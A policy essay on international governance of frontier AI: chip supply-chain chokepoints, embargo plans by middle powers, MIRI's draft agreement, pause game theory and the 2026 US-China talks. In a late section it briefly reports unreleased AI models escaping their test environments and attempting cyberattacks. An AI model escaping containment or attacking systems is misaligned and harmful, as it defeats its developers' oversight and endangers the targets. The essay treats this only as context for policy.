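An advanced AI chip goes through the following steps.

1. Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon, all American companies, designs the chip.
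2. ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits on silicon wafers. Nobody else makes these machines.
3. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations.
4. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory.
5. TSMC packages the logic and memory together on a base with dense wiring, so that data can move between them quickly.
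6. Cloud companies and laboratories install the finished chips in data centres, most of them American.

ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and the memory plants are supply-chain chokepoints because only one or a few firms can provide each of them. The Netherlands and South Korea could join a treaty in the ordinary way. Taiwan, which makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips according to Insurance Journal (2026), would find that harder. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, China claims it, and it relies on American weapons for its defence. Without Taiwan, a treaty would not directly control fabrication and packaging.

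#### New chips and installed chips

How soon an embargo would hurt depends on which step of the supply chain it targets. If ASML stopped its deliveries, TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already has until they needed parts or repairs, so the embargo would mainly delay new factories. If SK Hynix and Samsung withheld memory, Nvidia's output would fall as soon as its stocks of memory ran out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three memory makers have effectively sold out, so Nvidia could not simply order more from Micron.

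Neither embargo would switch off chips that are already running. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 41 million of them will be in the United States and China, roughly twenty times as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. As MIRI points out, the chips will eventually fail or become obsolete, but this will happen slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59 per cent would still work after five years (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

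An embargo would therefore mostly prevent growth. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the two states would have about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and 250 million a year later. A complete embargo from January 2027 would hold them at 41 million, 60 per cent less than they would otherwise have had after one year and 84 per cent less after two. Timing matters a great deal because, at this rate, the stock an embargo can't affect doubles about every nine months.

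American export controls on China are the closest thing to a test. They have kept Huawei's expected output for 2026 below 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but they took effect slowly because Chinese buyers stocked up. In December 2024 alone, before a new round of controls closed the Chinese market to it, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of memory to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could build about 430,000 of its 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 with what remains of the Samsung stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025.

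### A plan for middle powers to apply pressure

The most detailed plan for using such levers comes from the same team as *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. That earlier paper argues that once AI does most of the research needed to improve AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, until no other state can resist it. Middle powers that cannot compete would have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their independence afterwards. The new plan is meant to give them an alternative.

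Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. The agreement would also list forbidden kinds of AI research and set a penalty for each. As a non-member's research became more dangerous, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. They would all act at the same time so that the target could not single out one of them for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to military self-defence. A state could avoid the penalties by accepting inspections under a scheme such as MIRI's.

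The plan is meant to make membership more attractive as the coalition grows, until either superpower could seriously damage the other by joining and leaving it to face the rest of the world alone.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The population threshold is harder for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil together have roughly 30 per cent of world GDP but less than 12 per cent of the population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

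Neither threshold counts compute or any part of the chip supply chain. India, Indonesia, Brazil, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada could pass both, with about 21 per cent of world GDP and 28 per cent of world population. That coalition would not include the home countries of ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung. It would have some influence over chips through the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, but would otherwise have to rely on ordinary trade sanctions. The thresholds seem intended to test whether a coalition is large enough to survive retaliation, and they do, but a coalition could pass them without being able to stop chip deliveries.

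#### Pressure on one member at a time

Critics of the plan object that even if members agree to share the burden of retaliation, Washington can still threaten or reward each of them separately. According to Brookings, it could respond even to much milder cooperation among middle powers by attaching conditions to exports of advanced chips, tightening the terms of cloud contracts, imposing tariffs on semiconductors, or using its military alliances to discourage governments from taking part.

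The United States has already drawn suppliers into its own policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says American chip controls pulled in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, though both still resist parts of them. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Nobody outside the department knows whether it will send the letter, but a treaty that restricted chip exports to the United States would surely conflict with those expectations.

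The plan's drafters accept this objection and say they did not have time to deal with it in the first version. One of them suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect, and argues that a government is hard to bribe once it believes superintelligence could kill its people or put them permanently under foreign rule. The second answer is better, because heavy penalties for leaving would also discourage states from joining. But it makes the coalition depend on governments holding that belief, and those that control the chokepoints would need to hold it most strongly.

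#### A state that expects to win

Another objection is that economic penalties may come too late. If American or Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was two to five years away and would give them a decisive advantage, they might accept enormous losses to build it first.

The authors largely agree. One calls the point reasonable and doubts that a coalition could form quickly enough to avoid using its harsher measures, but thinks economic penalties could at least slow the two programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent. The authors also concede in the plan that complete economic isolation may fail against a state that thinks victory is near. This follows from their own model. The more decisive the advantage of being first, the more reason middle powers have to form a coalition, but the less any trade penalty will deter the leaders. The plan therefore works best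 on governments that do not yet believe that being first would be decisive.

#### Suppliers that need American customers

The chip firms would have strong reasons to resist. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use roughly 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging, and in the second half of 2025 they bought nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Together they spent $52 billion on chip components that year. If South Korea stopped memory exports to American customers, SK Hynix and Samsung would lose almost all their high-bandwidth memory sales. Chinese buyers could replace those sales only if South Korea supplied China instead. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which would tie the company to them even more closely.

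TSMC is less dependent on AI, since the same four companies used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers. But many of its other large customers, including Apple and Qualcomm, are American too. The United States also claims legal authority over some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The light sources in ASML's machines come from its subsidiary in San Diego, so the United States could disrupt ASML's production in return.

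Sharing the cost of retaliation, as the plan proposes, would help governments more than companies. A fund could compensate SK Hynix for a year of lost sales, but replacing customers who had permanently moved their orders to Micron would be much harder.

An embargo on both the United States and China would also hurt the United States much more. Nvidia depends on TSMC and Korean memory for its entire output, while Huawei has already lost most of its legal access to these suppliers and could go on making some chips with Chinese memory. Washington would therefore see the embargo as favoring Beijing. Other trade measures could restore some balance, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption of semiconductor supplies in general. But members would then have to withhold the ordinary chips used in cars and phones as well, at great cost to themselves.

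Most writers who take the chokepoints seriously want middle powers to use them for something else. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, see them as a way to keep Washington selling its best models to its allies. Forethought, a research group, advises democracies to help the United States beat China and ask for favourable terms in return. Brookings warns against using the chokepoints to apply pressure at all, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers should want to avoid. A government cannot easily threaten to cut off chip supplies both to get access to better models and to stop them from being built. If it got access, it would have less reason to try to stop them.

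### When Washington cut off access

The United States can act much faster on its own, as it showed in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers, and that it applied even to foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night.

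The order made no exception for allies. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, which lost it along with everyone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the administration also appeared to push OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduces, and access began to return the next day.

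The US government does not seem to have been trying to coerce anyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. The episode is therefore good evidence that the United States can cut off access to a model, but weak evidence of how it would treat a coalition that restricted its chip supply.

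Still, the coalition is in the weaker position. An embargo on memory or lithography might take a year or more to hold American laboratories back seriously, because they could keep using the chips they have. Losing access to American models would affect hospitals, banks and ministries in member states within hours. Leicht (2025) had warned a year earlier, in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, that middle powers control neither the compute nor the models they depend on.

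American leverage also has limits. The order also hurt American users and Anthropic's business, although a company that checked its customers' locations could cut off selected countries more precisely. Only the two newest models became unavailable, and open-weight models that are a few months behind can substitute for them. Governments that prepare such a substitute can resist American pressure for longer.

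The cut-off might also make a coalition more likely. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate. But a government that wants protection from Washington doesn't necessarily want to stop frontier AI. If it felt humiliated in June, it may well conclude that it needs a powerful model of its own.

### Could frontier AI acquire a stigma?

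Armies gave up landmines most readily where they thought they could do without them, and hardly any business depended on selling them. Supporters of the landmine route might say their treaty never needed embargoes because it made mines shameful, but these conditions also helped. In 1997 Human Rights Watch persuaded 17 American companies, including Motorola, to stop supplying parts for mines. Motorola earned its money from phones and other electronics, so the promise cost it very little.

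Frontier AI is worth far more to the companies and governments that have it than mines are to armies. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that if progress accelerates, future models will have cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and that security agencies will want to keep these models from other countries. An army that stops using mines can use artillery or drones instead, but a government that stopped building frontier AI would have no obvious substitute if its rival carried on.

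A mine also has only one purpose, so campaigners could condemn the object itself. Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people by June 2026, and most of them presumably found it useful. Campaigners for an AI treaty would have to persuade these people that the product they use is acceptable but that building a much stronger one is shameful. That is possible, since many people accept medical research on viruses but not the creation of deadlier ones. But AI campaigners could not show photographs of victims, as the mine campaigners did, because the harm they most fear has not happened.

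#### Staff, investors and voters

Stigma would probably influence frontier laboratories most through their employees, because the laboratories need a small number of researchers who could easily find other work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, so its restraint was temporary, as American restraint on landmines had been.

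Some pressure already comes from company leaders. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made that September. They made these commitments without a treaty, so concern inside the industry does not depend on one. A treaty could give employees and journalists a standard for judging whether the companies kept their commitments. It would probably help much less in China, where employees and journalists have less freedom to challenge a national priority.

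Investors have more to lose by excluding AI companies than they did by excluding weapons makers. Norway's government pension fund has long excluded makers of cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but selling Nvidia and Microsoft, which are among its largest shareholdings, would be a far bigger sacrifice. The largest technology companies also fund much of their AI spending from profits, so they could continue even if some funds sold their shares. OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside money, so investors could influence them more easily.

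Voters can change American policy, but a foreign treaty is unlikely to sway them. The American presidents who followed the norm against landmines were already sympathetic to it. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections. A treaty might still help American politicians who want limits on AI, because they could point to other countries that had accepted such limits.

Stigma is more likely to work against particular practices than against frontier AI as a whole. A company or an army could refuse to publish a model that can help design a disease, or to let software decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and still keep most of what it values in AI. A treaty against such practices would resemble the landmine ban quite closely, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

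### Drafting a treaty early

Even if a treaty's members could neither cover much frontier AI nor force the United States and China to stop, they could have a text ready for when those two countries want one. Muhammad Amir makes a version of this argument in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article. Rivals may refuse to propose limits to each other because whoever goes first seems to be making a concession. A third country can offer neutral wording that both accept. Amir has in mind rules that each side would benefit from following regardless of what the other did, such as human control over lethal force and a crisis hotline. A halt to frontier development is harder because a state that stops alone may fall behind.

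Private authors have already drafted AI treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would ban dangerous AI development above a set amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of MIRI's proposal. Governments could add what private authors cannot, such as wording that dozens of foreign ministries have accepted and inspection methods that officials have tried in real data centres. South Korea or France could let foreign inspectors practise on its own chips without waiting for other countries.

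This idea has some historical support. Governments finished the Chemical Weapons Convention soon after the superpowers' 1990 deal partly because they had been working on it for years, but the superpowers had taken part in those talks. A closer precedent is the 1967 treaty that kept nuclear weapons out of Latin America. The region's own governments wrote it and attached a separate protocol for the nuclear-armed states. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979, but it did not require them to give up any warheads, only to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

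An early text also carries risks. It may go out of date, since a computing limit that looks sensible in 2026 could be far too high or too low by 2029. Drafters can reduce this problem by putting the numbers in an annex that a technical body can change. In urgent cases, MIRI's draft lets its technical body adjust the limits immediately, for 30 days unless the Executive Council objects. A more serious danger is that the text will offend the states its drafters hope will join later. Three nuclear-armed states responded to the nuclear weapons ban with a joint statement that they would never join it. A treaty that threatened the United States and China with economic isolation could hardly offer them neutral wording to adopt later. Middle powers may therefore have to choose between a treaty that applies pressure and one that the two countries could adopt, or at least put the penalties in a separate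 agreement.

The signs are mixed on how soon anyone might need the text. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. But Mahmood writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing, and The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen summit in November produced no significant agreement.

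Supporters of early drafting could test whether it saves time for a later agreement before any treaty is finished. American and Chinese officials might attend the talks as observers, or copy the draft's definitions into their own laws or negotiating papers. An American laboratory might agree to try the draft's inspection methods. Any of these would suggest that the work was saving time. If the United States and China instead began serious talks but wrote their own text from scratch, as the superpowers largely did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the early text would have had little value as a draft, however many states had signed it.

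## Does concentration make an agreement between the two states easier?

Even if a treaty against superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China, the two countries might still agree on one, since each would have only one other government to persuade. Social scientists had reasons to expect small groups to cooperate more easily long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

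### Why fewer parties should help

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are worse than small ones at acting on a common interest, partly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit its own effort produces. Suppose a state loses 30 units by restraining itself, and its restraint is worth 100 units to all the affected states together. If two states share that benefit equally, each gets 50, so either would hold back even if the other did not. If ten states share it, each gets 10, and none would hold back alone.

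This doesn't carry over exactly to superintelligence, because states don't divide up the benefit of avoiding a disaster. The number of states instead affects how much one state's restraint changes the outcome. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the United States could halve the total risk by stopping alone, while nearly 200 other states together could hardly change it.

The political scientist Kenneth Oye applied similar reasoning to governments in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). With more states, negotiators find it harder to learn what everyone wants, somebody is more likely to cheat, and the others find it harder to punish the cheat without hurting states that kept their word. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two states have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and 190 have almost 18,000.

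AI seems to offer a further advantage, since inspectors could start with the 60 or so largest data centres, most of them American.

### A draft built around two states

The most developed proposal of this kind is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be easier to change if few states have to consent, so they give control to an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. In May 2026, MIRI summarised the agreement's main limits as follows.

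- The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.
- A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would work on site.
- Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- A technical body can restrict or prohibit research that would make models much more capable or greatly reduce the computing they need.

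These limits are strict. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the ban would start at less than a tenth of that. If each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a generous assumption, a cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Colossus 2, with roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, could in principle do so in 14 minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor activity at the largest sites almost continuously, however few there were.

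The 16-chip rule also weakens the idea that concentration makes inspection easy, because a well-funded university laboratory has about 16 chips. The draft would make owners move such clusters into a manageable number of facilities, so the treaty would have to create part of the concentration that is supposed to make inspection easy.

Scher and colleagues would bring other states into the agreement later, but consider them necessary. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. States that joined could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and as a last resort cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities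 developing superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to follow if the United States and China lead. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet.

### What stands between the two

#### Rivalry and the American lead

Olson's arithmetic works if each state cares only about its own gains, but rival states also care about who gains more. The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern hinders cooperation most when there are only two states, because any advantage for one is a disadvantage for the other. In a larger group, a state that loses ground to one rival may gain on another. Having only two parties can therefore make rivalry worse, even though it makes bargaining simpler.

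The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which makes fair terms hard to find. An equal ceiling on training, such as the one MIRI proposes, would remove much of the benefit of that lead, and Scher and colleagues list this loss among the drawbacks of their proposal. A freeze at current levels would preserve the lead and leave China permanently behind. Washington and Moscow could agree on equal numbers of warheads because they already had roughly equal arsenals.

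Each side distrusts the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In China, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). The nuclear precedent can also put people off. When an American columnist mentioned it to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, 2026).

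#### Checking and enforcing the limits

Verification would begin with a dispute about how many chips China has. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would fill about 18,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit. China would have to declare chips its companies were not supposed to own, and the United States would have to decide whether to believe the total.

MIRI's draft has each country run its own intelligence effort alongside the joint inspections, so neither has to trust the other's declarations. This should work reasonably well for large data centres. It would work much less well for research, where the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers, because an engineer in either country who found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power could keep the method in a notebook.

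Private companies would also complicate an agreement between the two governments, because the US government would have to restrain several firms whose investors have paid for growth. It has the legal means to do so, as the order to Anthropic in June showed. Keeping a limit in place for decades would be harder, because a later president could abandon it. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which would slow that down but not prevent it.

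But some of the companies may not object. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development after unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A leader who wants to slow down but fears falling behind competitors has good reason to welcome a rule that binds everyone.

### When would self-interest favour a pause?

Roussel and colleagues used a game-theoretic model of two states to test a claim often made by critics of a moratorium, that each state does best by racing whatever the other does. They find that whether the claim holds depends on how bad the states think a loss of control would be. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

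Each state in the model chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C. A winner loses control 15 per cent of the time if it raced and never if it paused. Racing also improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

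A state will match its rival's pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × p − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), B measures how much racing helps against a paused rival, and p is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. With evenly matched states, a winner that takes everything and little doubt that superintelligence is possible (W = 1, B = 1.5, p = 0.5), the threshold is

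(1 / 0.15) × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6

A similar formula gives the point at which a state pauses even if its rival races. The results differ between equal and unequal states.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state ahead, with an 88% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Leader pauses, follower races |
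| 5 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

An American lead therefore has mixed effects. It raises the threshold for the follower's restraint from 1.6 to about 3.6, because a pause would probably leave the follower in second place. But above that level, both states pause without needing to trust each other. Equally matched states do so only above about 8.9.

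The result depends heavily on what counts as a pause. In the model, the contest continues safely during a pause, and the state that is ahead will probably still win. MIRI's ban could last decades and would prevent either state from winning, so a leading state that accepted the model's pause might well reject MIRI's. The model also omits verification, later moves and domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause. This expectation supports the small-numbers argument, but it rests on earlier research, not their own calculations.

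Their optimism about the real world rests on evidence that people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In this model, a president who thinks the danger is small will race regardless of public opinion.

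### Pressure or reassurance?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib want the United States to use its lead as leverage for a pacing deal, in which both countries would slow frontier development without necessarily stopping it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will reject any such deal that keeps it in second place permanently. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to "throttle" China to get a mutual deal. Export controls on chips are the obvious tool, since Huawei cannot come close to replacing Nvidia's output.

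The threat can work only if China would be better off agreeing than refusing. If Washington tightens its controls anyway, Beijing gains nothing by making concessions, and it may doubt that the controls would ever be lifted. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Offering chips as a reward may not work well either. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it is allowed to buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply.

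Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between trading the controls for concessions and enforcing them strictly, and predicts something in between. That would suit Goldstein and Salib's plan poorly, because the plan needs controls that are strict enough to hurt and that Washington is still willing to trade away.

Thorbecke takes nearly the opposite view and wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side uses catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. The moratorium model gives some support for reassurance. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the threshold at which equal states can agree to pause would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 in the model. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could lower the threshold in this way, though it is hard to see what would make one believable.

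### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the United States and China were preparing to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year suspension, and they had very little to build on. Biden and Xi had agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts.

The laboratory leaders' appeal raised expectations that month. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to take up the idea directly. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but a deal on the most dangerous risks possible, and the outcome was narrower than even that.

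| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must tell the other |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent | What counts as a major operation, and how either side could check |

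Neither meeting produced a limit on training, chips or research.

#### Washington

Before the Washington summit, officials held the first round of the AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

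The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the name sounds more ambitious than the forum is, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The administration also announced that China had agreed to use the term, yet the Chinese government's statement refers to an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

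In Washington, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

#### Shenzhen

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the meeting, there was still no public information about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

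The day after Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent announced their pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, which may be why it was possible, since requiring a general to approve a strike does not slow down a laboratory. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

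The disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

MIRI proposes a gradual path to a treaty, so these results are not necessarily a failure by its standards. The path begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, while each country starts to track its own chips. The next stage adds secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and limits are negotiated only after that. The September channel is part of the middle stage. Using it to announce large training runs in advance would be a much better sign of progress towards limits than another pledge about weapons.

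The record so far modestly supports the argument that having fewer parties makes agreement easier. The two governments restarted talks and set up a channel within weeks, without needing anyone else's consent. But having only two parties did not help them agree on anything that would have required either one to give up its position in the race.

### What would be left for other states

A two-state deal would still need other countries to take part. The 18 per cent of the world's compute outside the United States and China would come to about 9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, more than four times what OpenAI was using a year earlier. If those countries stayed out and somebody pooled enough of these chips, the two leaders' restraint would benefit a new competitor.

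The United States and China would also need cooperation from the countries that make the chips. MIRI's draft agreement would monitor chip factories and shut down those that refuse, so inspectors would have to work in Taiwan and South Korea, and probably at ASML in the Netherlands. These suppliers would be in a stronger position than under an embargo aimed at Washington and Beijing, because both governments would want their help. They would still lose sales if the limits reduced demand for chips, and could reasonably ask for compensation.

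Other states could provide inspectors whom both sides accept, or check customs records and electricity use for signs of secret data centres. They could also host talks, as Finland and Austria did in Helsinki and Vienna for SALT I, though neither country had nuclear weapons. This work requires trained staff and the trust of both governments, but not a frontier laboratory. South Korea and Japan have the expertise, but as American allies they might find it harder to win China's trust than Brazil or Switzerland would.

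#### A treaty that favours its authors

Other states would also have to examine the terms carefully. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council decides unanimously, can veto the technical body and approves short-notice inspections. As summarised, those rules would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own soil, while Germany or India could not. The Council could admit more members only if the existing ones agreed.

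A deal written by the United States and China could entrench their dominance. A ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would apply to everyone, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. But the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues preserves access to existing AI that they consider safe. American and Chinese companies could keep selling models they had trained far above the limit before it took effect, while nobody else could legally train comparable ones. The restrictions on research would also stop other countries from catching up through better methods. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would.

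Open-weight models reduce the problem, since other countries could keep the ones they had already downloaded. A continued race might also leave those countries further behind than a freeze would. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept an unequal treaty to prevent it, but those who think the danger is small will see the treaty as two rivals agreeing to keep other countries out of the market.

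Other governments could ask for permanent seats on the Council, inspections that no single member can block, and guaranteed access to the remaining models on fair terms. They might also want a fixed initial term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the agreement, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States with chip factories could make these terms a condition of admitting inspectors. States without them would have less to offer, and would do better to bargain alongside the chip-making states before the United States and China agree on the text.
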